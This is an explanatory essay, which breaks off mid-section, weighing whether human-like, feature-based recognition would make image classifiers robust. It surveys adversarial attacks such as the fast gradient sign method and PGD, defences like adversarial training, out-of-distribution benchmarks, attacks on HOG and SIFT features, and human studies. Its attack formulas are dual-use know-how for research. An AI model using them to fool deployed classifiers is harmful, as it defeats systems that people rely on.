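# Whether holistic, feature-based recognition would make image classifiers more robust

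## The argument and the two kinds of error it concerns

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "golf ball" or "lighthouse", from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They do very well on new photographs of the same sort, but on other pictures they make mistakes that people seldom make. A little noise, a drawing instead of a photograph, or a change too faint to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

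One common explanation is that people recognise an object from a few prominent, stable features that they take in together, while networks pick up fine detail in the pixels. If so, a machine built to recognise objects as people do should make fewer such mistakes. This explanation does not separate mistakes on images unlike the training images from mistakes that an opponent causes on purpose, although researchers measure the two differently.

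### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A deep network's answer depends on pixel-level detail, such as fine texture and local colour.
2. People's answers depend on salient features that survive changes of view, light and style, and people take those features in as a whole.
3. This is why people resist both unfamiliar images and deliberate attacks.
4. A machine that recognised objects from such features would resist both as well.

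Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) come close to stating the first three outright in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*. They argue that networks succeed by exploiting low-level features in a way that people do not, and therefore struggle with "out-of-distribution or adversarial input", whereas the human visual system treats an object as a whole and relies on its contours. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023) supply the remedy in *Extreme Image Transformations Facilitate Robust Latent Object Representations*. They write that someone looking at a tree through a dust storm may not be able to name the species but will not mistake it for an animal, because people extract the tree's salient feature. A network that learned such features could ignore the rest of the image, including much of what an attacker can alter.

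Other researchers have reached similar views. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) say that convolutional networks rely on high-frequency texture that people consider superficial, and they trained networks to do without it. In *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) argue more generally that brain-inspired design would increase resistance to attack, though they concede that such designs are still less accurate overall than conventional ones.

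The argument is most persuasive when applied to an actual attack. Changing every pixel by one or two per cent of the brightness range moves no contour and removes no ears or wheels, so it should not change a label that depends only on those features. Similarly, a charcoal sketch discards colour and texture but keeps the outline, so a classifier that used the outline should still recognise the object. But a machine has to compute the outline from the pixels, and that computation may itself be easy to disrupt. The third premise also contains an implicit causal claim, but people differ from networks in many ways besides the features they use. Malik and colleagues themselves mention prior knowledge and the feedback connections of the primate visual system.

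Their own experiment partly supports the argument. They scrambled pictures from ten classes in various ways, trained networks on each kind of scramble, and showed 102 of the images to 32 people. When they cut pictures into square blocks and rearranged the blocks, a standard network called ResNet-50 scored between 85% and 87% at every block size, about the same as on intact pictures. People did worse as the blocks got smaller. On the most destructive transformation, which flattened the picture into a single row of values, people were guessing while ResNet-50 scored 76%. So a network can learn these classes without the arrangement of the object. But each network had trained on more than 9,000 images with the same scramble, while the people had practised on eleven images in all, so the results are a poor guide to what a network uses after ordinary training.

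The 2023 paper by Malik and colleagues tests the remedy but does not keep the two kinds of error separate. They retrained ResNet-50 on scrambled photographs, then tested it on photographs with added Gaussian noise (random speckle). At the heaviest noise level, accuracy was 6.7% without scrambling in training and 46.7% when half the pixels in the training images had been shuffled within large blocks, which damages local detail but preserves the overall layout. Moving the blocks around instead, which preserves local detail but destroys the layout, gave only 7.2%. This pattern fits the argument, but it would also be expected if pixel shuffling simply gives the network practice with noise. Shuffling half the pixels across the entire image gave slightly higher accuracy, at 48.0%. Malik and colleagues describe these results as resistance to "adversarial attacks", but the noise was random rather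 than chosen to defeat the network, and they leave attacks by an opponent who knows the network to future work.

### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. A picture of 320 by 320 pixels has 307,200 numbers, which programmers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A network passes this array, x, through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small filters across the picture, computes a weighted sum of the pixel values under each filter, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on. Numbers in early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, while those in later layers depend on larger regions of the picture and can respond to more complicated patterns.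 The last layer produces one score per class, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training sets the weights, which can number in the millions. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over the whole collection of images.

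Training favours any feature (a quantity computed from the image) that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these features are non-robust, meaning that they predict the class on ordinary images but a small change to the image can reverse them. The calculus that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights also gives its gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker can use to change the image slightly in a way that increases the loss.

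### Errors that an attacker chooses

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed on purpose, usually within a small limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Formally, let f(x)ᵢ be the probability that the network gives to class i, and let x be an image that it correctly labels y. An attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and argmaxᵢ f(x + δ)ᵢ ≠ y,

with all pixel values staying in their legal range. The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the array. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most of this research uses, a common budget is 4/255, so that each colour value can move by at most four of its 255 steps. Attackers sometimes use other measures of size, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, explain: the 2-norm is the ordinary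 Euclidean distance between the two images, and the 0-norm counts how many values have changed. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, a targeted one only with a label picked in advance. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the whole network, weights included. In the black-box setting the attacker can only submit images and look at the answers.

The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

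x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases it. A budget of 0.25 is large but leaves the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset legible. With that budget, one network misread 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

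Small changes can do this because they add up. Suppose a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For the 307,200 values of the picture above, with shifts of 4/255 and weights of average size 0.01, the sum moves by about 48. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.09. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The attack has held up better than this explanation, which assumes that an image and its attacked version lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not. The arithmetic for a single sum still holds, and it also applies to features that span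 the whole image, because the effect depends on the total size of the weights relative to the margin of the decision, however widely those weights are spread.

Because the loss curves, one big step along the initial gradient can miss. Many small steps, with a fresh gradient each time, can follow the curve and need a smaller total change, as *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) notes. The standard repeated attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

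xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π clips the result back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

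The same paper put the main defence, adversarial training, into its usual form:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and then attacks the next batch using the updated network. Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. Any protection the method gives covers only changes within the chosen budget.

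### Why some defences look stronger than they are

Gradient attacks fail when the gradient is useless, even if adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein demonstrate this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD makes no progress. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing all the class scores by a constant restored the gradient and the measured robustness collapsed, even though the division changes none of the network's decisions.

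*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven depended on spoiled gradients. Some included a step that has no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. When a step had no derivative, the attack ran the real defence forwards and used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient backwards. Adversarial training was among the defences that held up.

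The paper also lists warning signs: a one-step attack beats a repeated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients do not, a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that these signs miss some cases. A clean result on the checklist therefore does not prove that a defence is sound, although researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

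A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, but even adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its inventors had claimed. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the original ones. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

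AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released the same year, automates part of the evaluation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences. It is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

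A figure from any of these tests is an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack could still lower it. Designs inspired by human vision need particular care because tracing an outline, picking out a part or running the image through a feedback loop can make the gradients used by many attacks unreliable.

### Errors on unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution error is a mistake on an image that differs in kind from the training images, with no attacker involved. Standard machine learning theory's guarantees of good performance hold only if training and test images come from the same source, and in practice they often don't. Researchers measure the resulting drop in accuracy with test sets that each change something specific about ImageNet's photographs.

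ImageNet-C changes the quality of the picture but not the object, its pose or its background. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs. *RobustART* (2021) groups these corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

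Two other sets change the style of the images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The images came from searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and paid workers removed the false hits. Wang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch alongside their training method. It contains sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in classes and number of images. Both sets are natural tests of the holistic argument because they keep much of an object's shape while changing its texture and colour.

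For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a classifier could not rely on certain objects usually appearing in certain places. Recognition systems of the time did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

The A in ImageNet-A stands for adversarial, but the dataset, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs. Its makers downloaded large numbers of pictures and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The final set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. Mistakes on these images are out-of-distribution errors, though the selection resembles an adversarial attack in that the images were chosen using a network's own failures.

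Each of these sets covers only the changes its makers thought of, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that there is still no principled way to analyse robustness to changes of distribution.

### Why the two errors can come apart

Out-of-distribution error is an average, the share of images occurring in some new setting, such as fog or cartoons, that the network gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share of ordinary images that an opponent could make the network get wrong by choosing a change within the budget. An image counts as wrong even if only one of the permitted changes would fool the network.

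A network can therefore do well on average and very badly in the worst case. The points that fool it may fill such a tiny fraction of the space around an image that random noise almost never lands on one, while an attacker who follows the gradient finds one easily. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training digit classifiers on images with random noise as large as the changes the attacker was allowed to make. The classifiers still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as without noise training. Adversarial training with the same limit reduced the error to 17.9%.

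Protection against the worst case covers the average case only for changes within the budget. Fog and cartoon drawings change pixel values by far more than 4/255, so a network could resist every permitted attack and still fail on them. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), adversarial training lowered performance on the hard natural photographs of ImageNet-A and a companion set.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common, unplanned image degradation.

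The claim that human-like recognition would make machines robust therefore contains two predictions, and one could be true without the other. A network that used outlines might recognize sketches far better than today's classifiers, but an attacker with a budget of 4/255 might still fool it on most photographs. High accuracy on noisy pictures, such as Malik and colleagues reported, would not rule out this vulnerability.

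## Pixels and features: what deep networks already use

The first premise of the holistic argument is that a deep network's output depends on pixel-level detail. "Pixel-level" can mean at least three things, and only one of them would explain why faint changes to an image make networks misclassify it.

Deep networks work from pixels in the sense that their input is an array of pixel values, but human vision also starts from point measurements. Each light-sensitive cell in the retina responds to the light on one tiny spot, and the brain has to work out an object's shape from those responses.

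It can also mean that the network relies on small regions of the picture, such as a patch of fur, instead of the outline of a cat. Researchers test this directly by confining a network to small patches or rearranging an object's parts.

It can also mean that the decision changes when pixel values change by a tiny amount. Attackers exploit this weakness, which does not follow from either of the other meanings. For example, a classifier might base its decision only on whether a single patch 16 pixels wide is bright or dark. If the two classes differ there by half the brightness range, a change of 4/255 per pixel value cannot alter the decision. A change that small may still alter the decision of a classifier that combines evidence from the whole picture.

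A feature can be as small as one pixel or as large as an object part or a whole object, so it isn't useful to say that people use features and networks use pixels. A system could even recognize whole objects from pixel values, by storing each familiar object as one complete list of those values and judging new pictures by their overall similarity to it.

### How small changes add up across a whole picture

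Two simple classifiers show when the build-up of small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described is enough to change an answer. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker facing a cat lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. With a budget of 4/255, the score falls by

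150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

Whether that changes the answer depends on how far the score was from zero, which depends on where the positive and negative weights lie. Suppose first that all the positive weights are in the left half of the picture and the negative ones in the right half. The score then measures how much brighter the left half is. If cat pictures are brighter on the left by 0.2 on average, a typical score is about 150, and the attack lowers it only to about 127. To reverse the answer, the attacker would have to move every value by more than 25 of its 255 steps.

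Now suppose the weights alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the pixels under positive weights are brighter by just 0.01 on average, the score is about 7.5. The same attack lowers it to about −16, though a change of less than two steps per value would have been enough to make it negative.

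Both classifiers use the whole picture, have weights of the same size and lose the same 23.6 points. The left-right classifier withstands the attack because the classes differ widely on the quantity it measures. This supports part of the intuition behind the holistic argument, since large, high-contrast differences are hard to erase with faint changes. But using the whole picture does not by itself protect a classifier, because each extra pixel in the sum gives the attacker another value to change.

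*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) provides some evidence on that last point. It compared two ways of summarising handwritten digits before classifying them. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes an image by weighted sums that generally involve all its pixels, while sparse PCA sets many of the weights to zero. Under a one-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse PCA but close to guessing with ordinary PCA. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, but the result is evidence against any simple rule that features spread over more of the image are more robust.

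### Features that predict the class but fail under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this distinction a formal definition. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. For convenience they rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

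E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. In other words, the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature is one that meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. The chessboard score is an example, while the left-right score can meet both conditions.

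Under these definitions, a feature can be any size and need not be visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, they ran two experiments. The first tried to remove such features from the training data. They took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded the values in its next-to-last layer for each training photograph. Then they altered a different, randomly chosen photograph in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same values, and gave the altered image the label of the photograph it now matched. Anything else left over from the random photograph was unrelated to that label, so in principle only the features used by the robust network could predict it. They then trained a new network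 on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs.

As a control, they rebuilt the pictures from the features of an ordinary network. The budgets in the table are Euclidean distances. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy, no attack | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
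|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows were trained the same way, so the difference between 48.20% and 0.82% came from the pictures. But training on the rebuilt pictures gave a network only part of the robust network's resistance.

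The second experiment did the reverse and made non-robust features the only reliable guide to the correct class. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would give that answer, and relabelled it with the wrong class. To a person, the pictures looked normal but had incorrect labels. When the wrong classes were picked at random, a new network trained on these pictures still identified 63.3% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test photographs. On a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%.

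A stricter version labelled the images in each class as the next class in the list. A network that learned what the pictures visibly showed would then get the test photographs systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the grouped ImageNet. The faint patterns the attack had added therefore carried information about the classes, and the network learned them even when visible features indicated a different class.

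This also helps explain why an attack computed on one network often fools another, since different networks can learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original ResNet-50.

### Objections and later tests

Other researchers soon tested these claims, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected the exchange. One concern was that the attacks might have added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. They are less likely to explain the next-class version, because a faint trace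 of the right class would have to outweigh the much stronger visible features of the wrong one.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks use no generally useful feature. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as his target, then searched for changes that would fool the target while the other ten still gave the right answer. With changes limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8%, whereas standard PGD had fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with his own attacks, the new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test photographs, because it had learned to match the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels.

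His second example bears more directly on holistic recognition, because it shows that a classifier can be fragile even when the only useful feature is stable, prominent and as large as the image. He generated images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, but lost that robustness as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels.

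Ilyas and colleagues claimed that useful non-robust features exist and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use them, but accepted that adversarial examples can also have other causes. They counted Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since attacks that gave a new network nothing useful to learn also failed to fool other networks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned whether these features are useful in any deeper sense. Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and used each to train networks by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which were self-supervised, the network learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on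 what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original photographs. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

That conclusion narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but gives little support to the first premise. A network trained with labels will still use a shortcut that works only in training with labels. Changing the training method did not remove the weakness either, because the self-supervised methods had their own non-robust features, which also failed to transfer to other methods.

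Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the experiment with robust features. They used AutoAttack, at a budget of 4/255, to test networks trained on robust versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was about 3.5% after training with labels and 0.23% after the least robust of the four methods. Their budget and attacks differed from those in the original experiment, and random crops and other alterations to the images during training can also shift such results considerably. Still, training on images rebuilt from robust features was clearly no substitute for adversarial training.

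Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many attacks belong to each type. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% with random labels, close to the original result, and 33.4% with next-class labels, about ten points below the original. Then they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. An attack that changes a feature networks generally learn should also change the copies' outputs, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should barely affect them. They scored each successful attack by how far it shifted the copies' class probabilities, relative to the usual difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

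At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks shifted the copies by less than a tenth of that difference. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So very faint attacks mostly exploited quirks, while stronger ones mostly changed shared features. In a separate test, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacks designed to affect only one network. The network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, whereas standard attacks kept their effect about 95% of the time. The scoring method depends on copies trained from different starting points learning the same features, which may not happen with every design.

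They also found why training on pictures rebuilt from robust features gives so little protection. When they repeated the experiment, the network trained on such pictures kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most successful attacks at 8/255 changed features that the copies shared, rather than quirks, so the network had learned non-robust features from pictures meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues argue that the features a network uses depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the pictures themselves. For the holistic argument, this means that cleaning up the training images would not be enough.

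### Edge histograms and keypoints under attack

Before deep networks became standard, engineers often chose the features and trained a classifier only to make the final decision. These older systems are another test of the argument, because their features describe edges and corners that a person could point to.

A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, records how edges run in each part of a picture. To compute it, a program converts the picture to grey and measures how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It then divides the picture into small cells, adds up the edges in each cell by direction, and rescales these totals across blocks of neighbouring cells to reduce the effect of contrast.

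The scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, describes selected points in an image. According to *Extreme Value Preserving Networks* (2020), it searches differences between blurred copies of the image for points that stand out, keeps the stable ones, gives each an orientation and a scale, and describes the area around each point with histograms of edge direction. Each description has 128 numbers. The VIPP Group's *VIPP TUTORIAL keypoint removal* (2012) explains that SIFT's designers wanted it to stay stable under changes of size, rotation, viewpoint and lighting. Its operations also resemble measured responses in the mammalian retina and the first stages of visual cortex, so SIFT is arguably modelled on biological vision.

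Some researchers expect such features to make classifiers robust. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (2023) builds HOG and SIFT into a recognition system for this reason. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) argues that SIFT descriptors change less than raw pixel values when someone perturbs an image. It illustrates this with Gaussian noise, but stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under attack.

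The weakness is older than deep learning for images. Serban and colleagues recount that researchers were fooling linear spam filters in 2004 by altering e-mails. Images designed to fool deep networks can also fool kernel methods, an older family of classifiers.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures using a deep network, VGG16, then gave them to classifiers that saw only HOG features. With one-step attacks at 4/255, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. A second deep network, AlexNet, lost 14.4% on the same attacks. Wider HOG blocks reduced the loss, but even with the best setting, the accuracy of a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, fell from 86.2% to 59.8%.

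The largest drops probably exaggerate the attack's effect, because Hsain and colleagues trained and tested the HOG classifiers on the same pictures. With the basic settings, the kernel machine scored 74.3% on its training pictures and 31.0% after the attack. But it scored only 33.4% without any attack in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on pictures kept out of training, so much of the apparent damage may have been the loss of memorised answers. The linear support vector machine gives a cleaner comparison because it scored about the same on its training pictures (42.0%) as in cross-validation (41.3%). The attack reduced its score to 27.4%, roughly a third less. That is a substantial loss from an attack designed for a completely different system, although the classifier was already inaccurate.

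Transferred attacks like these are not adaptive, so they cannot establish that a system is safe, and their results can mislead. For example, *Visualization, Discriminability and Applications of Interpretable Saak Features* (2019) describes simple classifiers using another kind of engineered feature as robust, based on tests with images designed to fool a separate, pre-trained model. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10, the best classifier scored 74.6% on clean images, and the reported accuracy under a one-step attack was 49.5%.

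Direct attacks on HOG-based classifiers have produced mixed results. Hsain and colleagues cite a study that found nine HOG-based models for diagnosing orthopaedic disease highly vulnerable. They also cite a system combining HOG and SIFT that kept 81% accuracy at telling cats from dogs under a strong one-step attack, compared with 70% for a VGG network. They attribute the advantage to the system's design and combination of features, not to HOG itself. A one-step attack is also a weak test of a system whose gradients may be unreliable.

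Attacks on SIFT have a longer history. Image-forensics programs use SIFT to find regions copied from one part of a picture to another. In *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo describe how a forger can remove the keypoints so that the program finds no match. The removal can itself arouse suspicion, but that doesn't protect a classifier that doesn't check pictures for tampering.

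Attackers can also create matches. *Kornia* (2019) presents a software library that makes classical vision methods differentiable. The library's developers took two photographs that did not match and chose a geometric relation that should appear to connect them. They then adjusted the photographs by gradient descent, using the 2,500 strongest keypoints, until SIFT found matches that fitted this relation. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) adds that the false matches passed a geometric check, which accepts a set of matches only if their positions are consistent with one another. The attack therefore forged the arrangement of the features as well as the features themselves. It shows that a fixed, human-designed feature can give an attacker a usable gradient. It does not show that SIFT fails at 4/255, because neither description gives a perturbation budget and the attack targeted matching rather than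 object classification.

### What using features does and does not buy

Deep networks already classify by features, many of which carry real information about the class, but their training does not favor features that survive small changes to the image. The first premise is therefore right that networks are sensitive to such changes but wrong that a lack of features is the cause. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robustness will require explicitly building human preferences about features into training.

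Adversarial training does this in a limited way, by penalising any feature that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest change needed to alter the shared features of a CIFAR-10 network. This averaged about 3 of 255 steps per pixel value after ordinary training and about 13 after adversarial training. They also tried a method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. It reduced the number of attacks that exploited one network's quirks but left the average at about 3. Neither method gives the network information about objects, outlines or parts.

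A design based on human-like features could help against attack if the classes differed on those features by much more than an attacker can change, and if the computation that extracts the features and reaches a decision preserved that difference. Outlines meet the first condition in most photographs. Nakkiran's black and white images also met it, but the network did not meet the second.

A feature that survives small pixel changes can still fail on unfamiliar images. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so a large area of blue is useful for recognising them, and changing each pixel value by 4/255 can hardly remove it. It could therefore count as robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but it would still mislead a classifier shown a grey aeroplane in a hangar or a kite in a blue sky.

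## Human resistance to these errors and its possible causes

According to the second and third premises, people resist both kinds of error because they take in stable features as a whole. Human resistance to attack is hard to test, because an attacker works from a network's weights and nobody can measure a brain's weights. Researchers therefore attack networks and show the altered pictures to people. If the pictures don't fool anyone, human vision may be robust, or the attack may have failed because it was designed for a network.

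### Attacks on networks shown to people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed attacks on image classifiers to fool people as well. Each attack had to fool ten convolutional networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. In front of each network they put a layer that, like the eye, blurs the picture more towards the edges. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range, eight times the common ImageNet limit. Changes of that size are visible but generally don't alter what an unhurried viewer says the picture shows.

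Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns that limited further processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some photographs had the adversarial change added upside down. This added as much clutter but affected fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers. In the cat and dog group, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

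In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more often than chance in all three groups of classes, so the attack was steering their answers as well as degrading the picture.

The effect shrinks when people have more time. In an untimed version of the cat and dog task, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls. They concede that the attack may cause some of the effect by covering up informative parts of the picture.

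To look for subtler effects, researchers let people compare two versions of one photograph for as long as they liked, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, the attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", while the photograph showed neither. People sometimes had to pick the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one, so a general preference for the cleaner picture could not explain the result. Even at 2/255, the 389 participants' choices matched the attack 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The choices of a network not used to design the attack matched it 85.3% of the time.

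People also made few errors when they had to name a single attacked picture, even at 16/255. Human vision therefore registers some of the faint patterns that networks use, but these patterns rarely determine what people answer. This supports the claim that people resist small attacks, but not the stronger claim that they see only large, salient features.

### Guessing what the machine saw

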